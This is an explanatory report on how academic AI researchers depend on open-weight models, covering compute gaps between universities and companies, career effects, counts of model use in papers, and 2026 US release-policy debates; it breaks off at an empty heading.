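# Academic researchers' dependence on open AI models and their stake in release policy

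## What does it mean to depend on open models and have a stake in release policy?

Academic artificial intelligence (AI) researchers do much of their work on open-weight models, which companies build and then publish for anyone to download. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Few university departments could afford this, so what they can study depends partly on what companies give away. Release policy is the set of company or government rules on who may obtain a model or the methods behind it. Academics are subject to these rules and also advise the officials who write them, so their need for the models may influence what they say about the risks of publishing them.

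### Weights, training and a student's project

A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which together determine how it behaves. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (July 2026) compares the weights to dials. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the system can predict text and eventually write it. Anyone who has the file of weights and large enough hardware can run the model themselves.

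Pre-training, the first stage of training, is by far the most expensive because the model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of data. It uses most of the compute, or processing power, which researchers measure in GPUs (the chips that do the processing) or arithmetic operations. Fine-tuning is further, much cheaper training that adapts an existing model to a particular purpose. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights.

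A doctoral student might want to know whether a small set of worked examples can make a model better at mathematics. The student cannot pay for pre-training, but can download a model that a company has already trained, fine-tune it on the examples, measure the change and publish the new weights so that others can check the result.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did almost exactly this in *s1*. All ten were affiliated with Stanford or the University of Washington. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba had published. They gathered 59,029 questions, each with a written chain of reasoning, and cut them to 1,000 by removing badly formatted ones and any that two Qwen models could already solve, then sampling across fifty subject areas. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on sixteen H100 chips, or about seven GPU-hours, which *Deep Learning for Physicists*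 (2026) prices at a few tens of dollars. At run time, when the model was about to stop reasoning, the team's software blocked the stop marker and inserted "Wait", after which the model carried on and often corrected a mistake. On the thirty problems of a 2024 American school mathematics competition, the original Qwen model solved eight and the new one seventeen.

The few tens of dollars cover only the final training run. They exclude salaries, trial runs, data preparation and, most importantly, Alibaba's spending on pre-training, without which there would have been nothing to fine-tune. The project also used closed models, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access. Google's Gemini generated the chains of reasoning, and Anthropic's Claude graded answers during the filtering. A research group can therefore depend on open-weight models while also using closed ones, and losing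 either kind would have changed this study.

### The range from closed to open

Developers have more options than publishing a model or withholding it. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, which the table applies to the student's project.

| Level of access | What the student could do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read whatever the company publishes about the model |
| Hosted access, through an app or website | Type in questions and record the answers |
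| API access | Send thousands of questions automatically from a program |
| API access with fine-tuning | Have the company train a variant on the student's data, then use it through the company's service |
| Open weights | Download the model, run it, change it and, if the licence permits, publish the changed version |
| Weights, code and data, with restrictions on use | Also study the training data and code, within the terms of the licence |
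| Fully open | Do all of this without restrictions and, given enough compute, repeat the training from the start |

An API lets a program send requests to a model running on the provider's computers. Anthropic offered Claude 4 this way, and OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its API. The first four rows all describe closed models, since the weights never leave the company. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models.

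Structured access is a broader term for giving people controlled access to a model without handing over its weights. An ordinary API is a simple form. A more generous form would let approved researchers examine the model's internals, which ordinary customers never see. Some proposals would tie the level of access to how dangerous the model is. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues for tiers of release in which a developer opens a model further only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable.

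Most developers of downloadable models publish less than the term "open source" implies, though many people apply it to all such models. Open-source software normally comes with its source code and a permissive licence, but Meta's Llama models have restrictive licence conditions and come without their training code. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that people often confuse "open source" with "open-weight", and that with an open-weight model "we might not know what's in there".

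The *s1* project shows how the difference affects research. Muennighoff and colleagues made the fine-tuning, the last and cheapest stage of training, fully open. They published their weights, data and code, so anyone can repeat it in seven GPU-hours. They also checked their examples for overlap with the test questions. However, Alibaba published only the weights of the underlying model, so outsiders cannot run the same check on its pre-training data.

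### Why nobody can take a release back

A company that keeps its model's weights private can correct a fault for every user at once, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. A company that publishes the weights gives up all these powers. It can issue a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers post models and code, can delete a file, and Bengio and colleagues regard such deletion as a real barrier to casual misuse. Deletion does not stop a determined person who has saved a copy or found one elsewhere.

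Copies also change as they spread. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, pointed out that a user can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. If Alibaba deleted every official copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, most of what its pre-training produced would remain in *s1* and other models derived from it.

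Fine-tuning, the technique that makes the student's project affordable, also lets a malicious user remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Özcan and colleagues note that users can also weaken these safeguards by accident. Licences offer limited protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes despite terms that forbade it.

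This makes timing important for a government, which can act either before publication or afterwards on something other than the file, such as the companies that host a model or the agencies that buy services built on it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. How much caution a release deserves depends on its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. But for a researcher, permanence is an advantage, because the copy on the laboratory's machines keeps working whatever the developer later decides.

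### Why the question became pressing in 2026

On 17 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model close to the strongest American ones, and said it would publish the weights within days. The launch and new fears about cyberattacks revived efforts inside the US government to impose de facto bans on Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Within weeks, the White House released an AI framework that placed no restrictions on open models after their release, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described the treatment of Chinese models as "far from resolved". In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' IT systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT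 Systems* (2026). The joint House report followed in November.

The lawmakers focused mainly on businesses, examining Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. But universities also have reason to pay attention. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that there is "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones, and *s1* built on a Chinese model. The House Homeland Security Committee also lists academic researchers, alongside federal agencies and industry representatives, as participants in its closed-door roundtables.

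### Who counts as an academic

An academic here is someone whose main job or course of study is at a university or public research institute. This includes doctoral students, who do much of the hands-on work and have the least money of their own to spend on compute. It excludes company researchers, even those who publish in the same journals.

Many people belong to both groups. *s1* lists its first author under Stanford, the Allen Institute for AI (a non-profit) and the company Contextual AI. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, signs its foreword as a professor at the Université de Montréal and for Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded. Other academics hold a university post but get their salary or computing credits from a company's grant.

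Bengio and colleagues mark a source as "industry-affiliated" if a for-profit AI company published it or more than half of its authors work for one. By that rule, *s1* is not an industry paper, since one in ten of its authors lists a company affiliation. The rule is easy to apply but ignores funding, so a paper by five students on company fellowships would go unmarked.

These ties can change both what a person needs and what they stand to gain. A professor who spends two days a week at an AI company may run experiments on its computers and have little use for published weights, and may also own shares in the company. A restriction would affect a non-profit institute that publishes its own models as both a publisher and a user. Leaving out people with such ties would exclude some of the best-known people in the debate, but treating them as ordinary academics would hide their interests. It is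 better to class them by their main post and mention their other ties when discussing their opinions.

### Dependence, stake and bias

Academics depend on open-weight models if some of their projects would stop, shrink or cost more without the weights. A stake is what a person stands to gain or lose from a decision, whether or not it affects their views. A stake biases a researcher if it leads them to weigh the evidence differently than they would without it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and it usually happens without the person noticing.

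Researchers who depend on open models often, but not always, have a stake in release policy. Suppose a government forbids the release of new models above a capability threshold, a measured level of dangerous ability. A student whose project runs on an older model already saved on the university's machines depends on open weights but loses nothing. A professor who never uses open-weight models but owns shares in a company that sells closed ones has a stake without depending on open models. A researcher might also have a stake in restricting release, for example if their grants pay for the study of misuse.

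In public debate, people tend to infer motives from stakes. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote in July 2026 that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios also quoted an unnamed source who said those labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for a ban every few months. If accurate, that account is evidence of how the companies act, whereas their commercial interest alone is not. Yet OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) in the same month that he did not support a ban on Chinese open models, although they compete with his company's products. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, meanwhile described a world dominated by open-weight models as "a dystopian hellscape". A person can hold both views, and a company officer may have tactical reasons for either statement. Still, someone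 who knew only that both men worked for OpenAI could not have predicted what each would say.

The same caution applies to academics. Suppose the doctoral student needs a certain model for a thesis, and a legislator asks how likely it is that publishing the model will lead, within a year, to a serious cyberattack that would not otherwise happen. The student reads the available safety tests and answers 5 per cent. A colleague with equal expertise and no stake in its release reads the same tests and gives the same answer. The student has a stake in the release, but nothing here suggests that it influenced the estimate.

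Now suppose that the student, worried about the thesis, gives the alarming tests too little weight and answers 2 per cent. This answer is biased, but it may still be more accurate than the impartial colleague's higher estimate, because the tests may have exaggerated the danger. Only evidence about the model can prove the student wrong; evidence of bias can't. Bias does affect how far others should rely on the student's word. A legislator who has only the student's estimate to go on has good reason to ask about the thesis, but little reason if the tests can be checked independently.

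## How large is the compute gap, and what does it do to academic careers?

A doctoral student needs a company's model only if the university's own computers cannot train one. Those computers can often train small models, but they usually provide at most a hundredth of the compute needed to train the models that companies publish.

### What a university's computers can train

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. For a single experiment, the typical researcher could use four GPUs for days. Better-equipped researchers could use four for weeks or eight to sixteen for days. One in ten had access to the H100, then the newest data-centre chip. About 85 per cent had no budget for renting computers from a cloud provider. Long-term rental is expensive: a machine with eight A100s, the previous generation, cost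 less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

The sample is small, and the team recruited it through Twitter, word of mouth and university Slack channels, which may have attracted people unhappy with their computers. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), an overview for the Computing Community Consortium in the United States, still repeats the team's figures on GPUs and cloud budgets two and a half years later.

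A rule of thumb for estimating what four GPUs can do is that training a language model requires about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments into which software divides text. For each token, the model multiplies by every weight and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight.

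Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters and a company trains it on 15 trillion tokens. The training takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

An A100 can theoretically perform about 310 trillion operations a second, but chips spend some of their time waiting for data. If they reach 40 per cent of this speed, four A100s perform about 500 trillion operations a second and would take about 46 years to complete the training. The same formula applies to fine-tuning, which uses far less data.

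| Job, for a model with 8 billion parameters | Tokens | Operations | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a small dataset | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 16 minutes |
| Fine-tuning on a large dataset | 1 billion | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 27 hours |
| Pre-training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 46 years |

Training the model in the table would take decades even if the chips ran somewhat faster or slower than the assumed 40 per cent of their rated speed. Khandelwal and colleagues found that training with default settings took about six times as long as the rated speed implied, and that careful tuning then made it 4.3 times faster on average. At those speeds, the model would take about 110 years to train with default settings and about 26 years with tuning. To finish in 90 days at 40 per cent of rated speed, a university would need about 750 A100s. At $19,000 each, the price Khandelwal and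 colleagues give, the chips alone would cost about $14 million.

Their main point was more encouraging. Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter research model, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. By timing a few training steps and multiplying, they estimated that four A100s could do it in 18 days, which is feasible for a student who can wait and whose department is well equipped. Pythia-6.9B would take 170 days on the same machine, much longer than even the better-equipped respondents could expect to have it, and no single GPU that the team tested had enough memory to train it. Only 17 per cent of respondents pre-trained any models with under a billion parameters. Between 70 and 80 per cent used their GPUs for jobs such as fine-tuning, inference and training small models.

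### Who builds the largest models

Universities once built many of the largest models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined about 650 notable models, each of them highly cited, historically important or better than anything before it. It left out models that qualified only because many people used them, since companies can reach users more easily. Of the models in the top quarter for compute at the time, academic laboratories produced about 65 per cent in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. Teams with only company researchers produced about 81 per cent in 2022.

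These percentages compare each model with its contemporaries, so they do not show that academics started to train smaller models. The compute used to train machine-learning models doubled about every six months from the early 2010s, and university budgets could not keep up. The largest self-supervised model from an academic-led team, a protein model called ProtT5-XXL, used less than 1 per cent as much compute as the largest company model, even though the team could use supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

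Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives more recent figures. Of 95 notable models from 2025, 87 came from industry, five from collaborations between industry and academia, two from other organisations and one from academia alone. This count includes notable models of every size, so the 1 per cent academic share does not extend Besiroglu and colleagues' curve. It also relies on a database that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. Other compilers might have included more university work, but they would have had to include a great deal more to change the finding that most notable models come from industry.

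The gap extends beyond the largest models to the hardware used for ordinary papers. At NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, research teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams', according to Besiroglu and colleagues. About 30 per cent of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Chen and colleagues collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 and extracted the GPUs that each reported. After adjusting for year, conference and topic, they found that papers with an industry author reported 84.8 per cent more computing capacity than those without one. Among all papers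 that gave enough detail, median capacity rose from the equivalent of less than a third of an A100 GPU in 2020 to about four in 2025. Fewer than two in five papers gave both the type and number of GPUs, so the comparison leaves out most of the papers. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in how likely industry and other teams were to report their hardware.

### Why some surveys find little difference

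Some researchers have questioned whether compute is what holds academics back. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States, which received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two-thirds of those who completed it worked in academia. Ninety per cent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52 per cent said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of GPUs.

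Academics reported spending less on compute than company researchers, but Gelles and colleagues found no significant difference in the GPU-hours the two groups had used for their most demanding projects. Academics were also not significantly more worried about future access, though they were more likely to report that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) had reached a similar conclusion from a July 2021 survey of 312 NLP researchers. Most differences between job sectors were not statistically significant, and it found no evidence that industry in general had significantly more compute than academia. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 5,889 accepted papers on large general-purpose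 models with a survey of 229 first authors in late 2024. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, and the study found no strong correlation between computing resources and whether the research environment was academic or industrial.

These findings deserve weight, particularly because two of the studies asked researchers directly about their own projects. However, counts of GPUs or GPU-hours hide part of the gap because they ignore differences in chip speed. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, an A100 is more than four times as fast as the RTX 3090, a $1,300 desktop card that many academics use. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have used slower chips. When Hao and colleagues measured processing speed instead of the number of GPUs, industry dominated the upper range.

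A lack of statistical significance also doesn't prove that two groups are the same. Lee and colleagues divided respondents into five job groups, making ten pairs to compare, so they set a strict significance threshold of 0.005 for each pair. Their overall test indicated that access to GPUs differed between the groups, but no single pair passed the threshold. Only a quarter of the respondents came from industry, and a few people had far more GPUs than the rest, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

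Those few people largely explain how both sets of findings can be true. Of the 229 respondents who told Lee and colleagues how many GPUs they had, 62 per cent had fewer than eight. The fifteen who had more than a hundred each held 85.6 per cent of all the GPUs reported. Most company researchers, like most academics, work with modest equipment, while a small number of teams have thousands of GPUs and can train the models everyone else builds on. The gap between typical researchers is small because the typical company researcher is not on one of these teams. But these teams matter more for academics' dependence, because they decide whether there is a model to download.

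Gelles and colleagues' results may reflect this dependence. A researcher who can download an expensive model for free has less reason to complain about compute and more reason to want skilled colleagues and good data to use with it. Lee and colleagues point out that many researchers can only afford fine-tuning, which requires released weights. Free models may have made compute seem less important to the people Gelles and colleagues surveyed, but this is a conjecture. Testing it would require asking researchers how they would manage without published models.

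Both surveys are also old for this field. Gelles and colleagues sent out their main questionnaire in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. Hao and colleagues found that papers on large general-purpose models rose from about 2 per cent of accepted papers at the main conferences in 2022 to 35 per cent in 2024. In Gelles and colleagues' survey, the academics who used the most compute were the most worried, so if more academics now do compute-heavy work, average concern has probably risen.

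### Rich and poor departments

Computing resources vary widely across academia. A professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no computing cluster, only four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer. A Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share a new system, which turned out to have 10,000 H100s.

The same contrast exists within countries. In Germany, 55 of 64 universities run at least one computing cluster, but only eight of 38 universities of applied sciences do, according to *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026). Ten clusters serve only particular research groups, which can shut out a student who needs one for a thesis. In the United States, Allen and Taufer report that annual research spending at the 90th percentile of computing departments with doctoral programmes rose from $28.5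 million to $45.5 million in one recent year, while spending at the 25th percentile barely changed. Leading research universities also accounted for about 71 per cent of users of shared national computers between 2014 and 2023, although those computers exist partly to help those without their own.

Surveys tend to miss the researchers with the least compute. Lee and colleagues, for example, received no responses from Africa. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) repeats an estimate that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI researchers have the computing power for complex AI tasks. The figure is second-hand, but if it is roughly right, an academic with "four GPUs for days" is fairly privileged. Someone with a single desktop GPU cannot pre-train anything of interest but can still run and adapt a small published model. That researcher therefore has more to lose from a shortage of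 such models than a colleague with more compute.

### Reviewers, failed reproductions and citations

Academics advance by publishing, and reviewers decide what the main conferences publish. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 30.1 per cent of respondents said that reviewers had asked them within the past three years for experiments they could not afford, and 77 people said this had happened more than once. Asked whether the criticism was justified, 65.9 per cent thought it was not, though authors are not neutral judges of the reviews they receive. A reviewer may have a good scientific reason to ask whether a method still works on a larger model, but an author with four GPUs has no means of finding out.

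About a third of respondents (34.3 per cent) thought the community would often or always have valued their work more with more compute. Evidence from actual acceptance decisions is weaker. Hao and colleagues compared accepted and rejected papers at ICLR, the only conference in their study that publishes its rejections. The rejected papers had used fewer GPUs on average, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Some conferences have tried to correct for this. COLM, a conference on language models, tells reviewers to remember that most researchers lack large-scale compute, and accepts the risk that some small-scale results will not hold for bigger models.

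Reproducing other people's results is a more widespread difficulty. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 34.3 per cent of respondents often or always lacked the resources to do it, and another 41.4 per cent sometimes did. Students had the most trouble, and the difference between them and researchers at large companies was one of the few in the survey to pass the strict statistical test. This affects science as well as careers, because students do much of the checking a field relies on.

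Publishing a model removes some of the cost, because a student can test it without training it again. Three-quarters of respondents thought their work would benefit if developers released small versions of their models alongside the large ones. When Lee and colleagues asked how to encourage the release of models, 59.3 per cent supported a visible label on papers that release one, and 50.6 per cent wanted conferences to instruct reviewers to reward release. NAACL, an NLP conference, introduced badges similar to this label in 2022 and awarded 98 of them for trained models.

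Such rewards would give academics a second stake in release policy. Besides using other people's models, they would earn credit for publishing their own, and they would lose that credit under a rule against publication. But the 50.6 per cent figure doesn't measure opposition to restrictions, because the survey covered equity, the environment and peer review, not misuse, and the models available in 2021 were far less capable. A researcher could want reviewers to reward the release of a small translation model and still oppose publishing one that can find security flaws in software.

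The citation penalty for having little compute appears to be small, so an academic with few GPUs can evidently still write an influential paper. Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers with the most computing capacity held between 84 and 90 per cent of all reported capacity each year from 2020 to 2023, but received only 27 to 32 per cent of citations. With other factors held constant, ten times the capacity was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation ranking. On an alternative ranking, the rise was about 1.3 points and not statistically significant.

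The data have two limitations. They cover only accepted papers, so they exclude projects that researchers gave up for lack of compute. They also count only the hardware that authors reported using themselves. Chen and colleagues point out that a paper may rely on a company's computers through an API without reporting any GPUs. Similarly, a team that downloads a company's model weights and fine-tunes them on four GPUs appears in the data as a four-GPU project, although the company may have used thousands to produce the model. The small penalty may therefore depend on companies continuing to publish weights.

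### What students choose to study

Most of the effect on research may occur before anyone submits a paper. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 57.4 per cent of respondents had been unable to run an experiment important to one of their projects in the previous year because they lacked compute. Three-quarters of Gelles and colleagues' respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, although 43 per cent had never rejected one for that reason.

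Over time, researchers learn to avoid such projects. One of Gelles and colleagues' respondents described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and thought there were enough of those to fill several lifetimes. This is a sensible approach for a doctoral student, who has a few years and a supervisor's share of a cluster. It can also let other people's release decisions influence a career, since a student who plans a thesis around fine-tuning has to assume that suitable models will exist.

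Besiroglu and colleagues looked for this effect in about 1.2 million publications across 25 areas of machine learning from 2012 to 2021. They counted words such as "GPU", "billion" and "large-scale" in abstracts. A 10 per cent rise in these words went with a 1.73 per cent fall in the share of papers from academic-only teams, and within language modelling the fall was 2.76 per cent. They conclude that academics are moving towards research that needs less compute and towards work with pre-trained models from industry. The numbers fit this account, but the academic-only share would also fall if companies published more, or if professors stayed in the same area and found a company partner with the necessary GPUs.

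Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of what the field loses. In 2021 a model called CLIP made large advances in connecting images with text, and researchers credited its training objective, the task it learned to perform. About three years passed before controlled experiments showed that the objective deserved less credit. Such experiments require training several versions of a model that differ in only one respect. Academics are well placed to run them because they have no product to promote, but published weights are of limited help. Fine-tuning a finished model cannot show what a different pre-training method would have produced. A professor who works on questions that require pre-training therefore has more to gain from additional GPUs than from lenient release rules.

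Scarcity can have benefits too, as Muennighoff and colleagues' cheap fine-tuning run suggests. Allen and Taufer note that academics working under tight constraints have often developed ideas that others later applied on a larger scale. They worry more about the pursuit of grants. The US National Science Foundation, a major funder, approved 26 per cent of proposals one year and 19 per cent the next. Professors whose promotion depends on winning grants may choose fundable work over the work they consider most important. Allen and Taufer present this as a possibility to investigate, not an established effect. If it is real, compute is only one of several pressures on what students study.

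### Leaving for a company

Some academics get access to large computers by joining the companies that own them. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups. In 2025, during the current boom, Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Schneier on Security, *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, 2026).

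Such offers are rare, but the general trend is well documented. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to American census data on employment and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The top 1 per cent of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the difference in 2001. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study attributes the rise in departures to young researchers, many of whom join large, established companies. Researchers who move to industry permanently earn 63 per cent more than similar people who change jobs within academia. They also write 65 per cent fewer papers a year, while their patents increase more than fivefold.

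It is hard to tell how much of this movement is due to compute, because the same employers offer both more compute and higher pay. Gelles and colleagues found that people who used more compute were more likely to call it an important factor in leaving academia, which suggests that it matters to some. But the pay gap would give many researchers a reason to leave even if every university had a first-rate cluster.

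Joint appointments have allowed professors to use a company's computers without giving up teaching and supervising students. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that professors disagree about whether these posts are becoming rarer. One at New York University said they were, because companies now pay millions for a full-time commitment. If so, fewer students have a supervisor who can get them access to a company's computers, and more have to rely on what companies publish.

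Departures may also cause surveys to understate how much the shortage of compute has changed academic research, even if respondents describe their own situations accurately. Researchers who left universities for lack of GPUs would appear in later surveys, if at all, as well-equipped members of industry. Those who stay are more likely to have found work they can do with a few GPUs and a downloaded model.

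## Which models and methods does academic research run on?

Most research papers that use language models now use at least one open-weight model, usually a small one and often alongside a closed one. Two large counts from 2026 support this, though neither can show how many of the papers needed open weights. Researchers also depend on published training methods, which are harder to count and which companies seem to disclose less often now.

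### Two large counts

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles from all fields of science. A paper can name a model without using it, and some model names have other meanings, such as "Solar", which usually refers to energy from the sun. Dunivin's software first found every possible mention of 98 model families. Small classifiers then used the surrounding text to determine whether the name referred to a language model and whether the authors had used it in their research. A final step removed disclosures that ChatGPT had helped write the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The classifier that separated use from mention matched 89 per cent of its reference labels, which came from another language model that Dunivin had tested on 150 hand-coded passages.

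Dunivin then separated papers that used one model family, such as GPT or Llama, from papers that used several. Researchers who use one family often use it as a tool for some other purpose, while those who use several are more likely to be comparing models. In the first half of 2026, 44.0 per cent of single-family papers used an open-weight family, and 87.2 per cent of multi-family papers used at least one open-weight family.

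Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, covered a narrower field. They used Google's Gemma 4 to list every model that researchers had run in 74,029 papers published since 2018 from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. In a hand check of 100 papers, 94.6 per cent of the listed models were correct. The team repeated the exercise with a Qwen model, and the results matched Gemma's 96.7 per cent of the time.

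Of the papers published since 2023, 53.6 per cent used an open-weight language model and 47.8 per cent used a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A paper that used both counts towards both figures. Of the papers that used these closed models, 95 per cent used one from OpenAI.

### Why the percentages differ

Much of the difference comes from timing. The 53.6 per cent is an average over three and a half years, and researchers' habits changed quickly during that period, as Dong and colleagues' figures for the three main language-processing conferences show.

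| Year | Papers using an open-weight language model | Papers using a closed model from the three companies | Papers using an older model of the BERT type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23% | 33% | 82% |
| 2024 | 67% | 62% | 59% |
| 2025 | 82% | 65% | 44% |
| 2026 (to June) | 88% | 65% | 31% |

By 2026 the conference figure was almost the same as Dunivin's figure for papers that use more than one model family. The share of papers at these conferences that use closed models has held steady since 2025, and most papers now use both closed and open-weight models.

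The two counts also cover different disciplines. In Dunivin's count, the open-weight share for single-family and multi-family papers combined is about 72 per cent for 2026, compared with 88 per cent at the language-processing conferences. Computer science accounts for only 56 per cent of the single-family papers, and much of the rest comes from medicine, the social sciences and engineering. A hospital researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot can summarise patient notes may have little reason to set up a model on local hardware. But papers that compare many models will nearly always include an open-weight one. In Dong and colleagues' count, papers that used any open-weight model ran an average of 4.6 different models.

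Both headline figures leave out BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and its many descendants. Anyone can download BERT's weights, so both figures understate how common research on published weights is, and such research began well before ChatGPT. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers studying BERT at NeurIPS more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. They also noted that training even the medium and large versions of BERT could cost too much for a university project.

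### Using open weights and needing them

Neither count proves that researchers needed open weights to write a paper. Someone comparing ten models may include Llama because reviewers expect it, and could still publish a useful comparison of the other nine. Many cloud companies also offer open-weight models through an API, so an author may have used one without downloading the weights.

For their own project, Dong and colleagues ran Gemma on four GPUs to read the papers, though a closed model could probably have made similar lists for a fee. The *s1* team, by contrast, needed weights because they wanted to publish a fine-tuned model that others could run. Both projects would count as open-weight papers.

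Whether a closed model is good enough depends on the research question. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that researchers often choose a model without examining whether it suits their question. They point out that a sound conclusion often rests on assumptions that researchers can justify only with information available for open-weight models. By this standard, some of the papers that used closed models should have used open ones, and counts of model use could understate the need for weights as well as overstate it.

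Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looked more closely at what researchers do with open models. For *The Use of Open Models in Research*, they reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that named one of eight open model families in the title or abstract. They discarded papers in which researchers only mentioned a model or only prompted it. In the remaining 258, researchers had used a model in a way that required its weights, or that a company's API would have allowed only in a limited form.

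Fine-tuning was the most common activity, in 67 per cent of these papers. Researchers examined a model's internal workings in 27 per cent and compressed a model to run on cheaper hardware in 27 per cent, with some papers involving both. In fewer papers, they altered a model's design, continued its pre-training or joined it to another model. A team at Cairo University, for example, combined an image model trained on chest X-rays with a language model to draft radiologists' reports.

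Researchers did much less with closed models. In all 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, they prompted the model and studied or used its answers. Miller and colleagues had to search separately to find eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model through OpenAI's API.

The 67 per cent covers only papers that Miller and colleagues chose for their use of weights, not all research. The sample also ends in 2024 and favours well-cited papers. Miller and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI's service would have been enough for some of the fine-tuning papers, because those papers did not report how much data they used. Still, the large contrast with closed models suggests that many researchers who download weights need them for their work. Applying the same test to a random sample of Dong and colleagues' papers would give a rough estimate of how many needed the weights, but nobody appears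 to have done this.

Of the papers that required weights, 87 per cent had at least one author from a university or other educational organisation, and 50 per cent had at least one from a company. This is weak evidence that academics depend on weights more than companies do, because universities publish more of their research. The two larger counts also include company researchers, so their percentages are only approximate for academics.

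### Most of the models are small

The median open-weight model in Dong and colleagues' count has 8 billion parameters. Models with 7 or 8 billion make up 44 per cent of the mentions for which they could establish a size. The 7-billion size appears in 12,198 papers and the 8-billion size in 8,826, while the next most common, 70 billion, appears in 4,605.

These sizes suit the hardware that most academics have. Weights usually take two bytes each, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes of memory and fits on a single RTX 3090 desktop card. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes, so running it requires several data-centre GPUs or heavy compression. Academics can therefore run and adapt the typical model they use, but pre-training one would take decades on four A100s.

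Running a model with free weights still requires a GPU, and this affects who benefits. Dong and colleagues found that in 2025 a country whose share of papers using open-weight language models was 10 percentage points higher had, on average, 32 per cent higher income per person. For older BERT-type models, a share 10 points higher went with 26 per cent lower income. Use of the largest open-weight models, those above 70 billion parameters, was the most concentrated in a few institutions. These are correlations, and they exclude countries that published few papers. But they suggest that researchers in poorer countries, who in principle have the most to gain from free models, are often still working with the previous generation.

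### From Llama to Qwen

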